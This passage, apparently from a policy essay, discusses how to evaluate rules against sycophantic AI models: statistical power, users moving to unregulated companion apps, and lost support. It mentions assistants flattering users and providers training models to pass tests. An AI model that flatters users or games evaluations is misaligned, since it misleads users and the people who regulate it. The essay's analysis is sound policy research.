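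A real rule would probably have a smaller effect, because the 4.3 points are the difference between warm and cold models, and few legislators want to make every assistant cold. Kirk's comparison also had only about 800 people per group. By the standard used here, that gives barely better than an even chance of detecting a 4.3-point effect, and significant results from trials with low power tend to be overestimates. If the true effect is half as large, a trial needs about 6,200 people per group. That is a lot for a university to recruit, but a tiny fraction of a large provider's users.

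### Signs that a rule has failed

If test scores improve but users stay just as attached, the provider may have trained its model for the test, or the tested behavior may not have been causing the attachment. A rule against sycophancy aims to improve users' judgment and could succeed without reducing their hours of use, since people may use an honest assistant as much as a flattering one. Researchers could evaluate such a rule by asking users, a few weeks after a quarrel, whether they apologized or made up.

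Users may also move to apps that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose someone who spent 60 minutes a day on a regulated assistant now spends 35 minutes there and 20 on an unregulated companion app. The regulated provider's data would show a 42 percent drop, but the person's total use would have fallen by only 8 percent. Craig and colleagues describe a similar problem with smoke-free schools in Europe, where interviews with pupils suggested that the policies had moved smoking elsewhere.

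The loss of useful support is harder to detect, because people who stop using an assistant disappear from the provider's data. Surveys should include former users and ask whether they talked to anyone the last time they were upset. If more of them say "nobody" than before the rule took effect, the rule has taken away help without replacing it. A fall in conversations about suicide could mean that fewer users are suicidal or that suicidal users have stopped telling the assistant. Researchers would need figures from crisis lines and hospitals to judge which is more likely.
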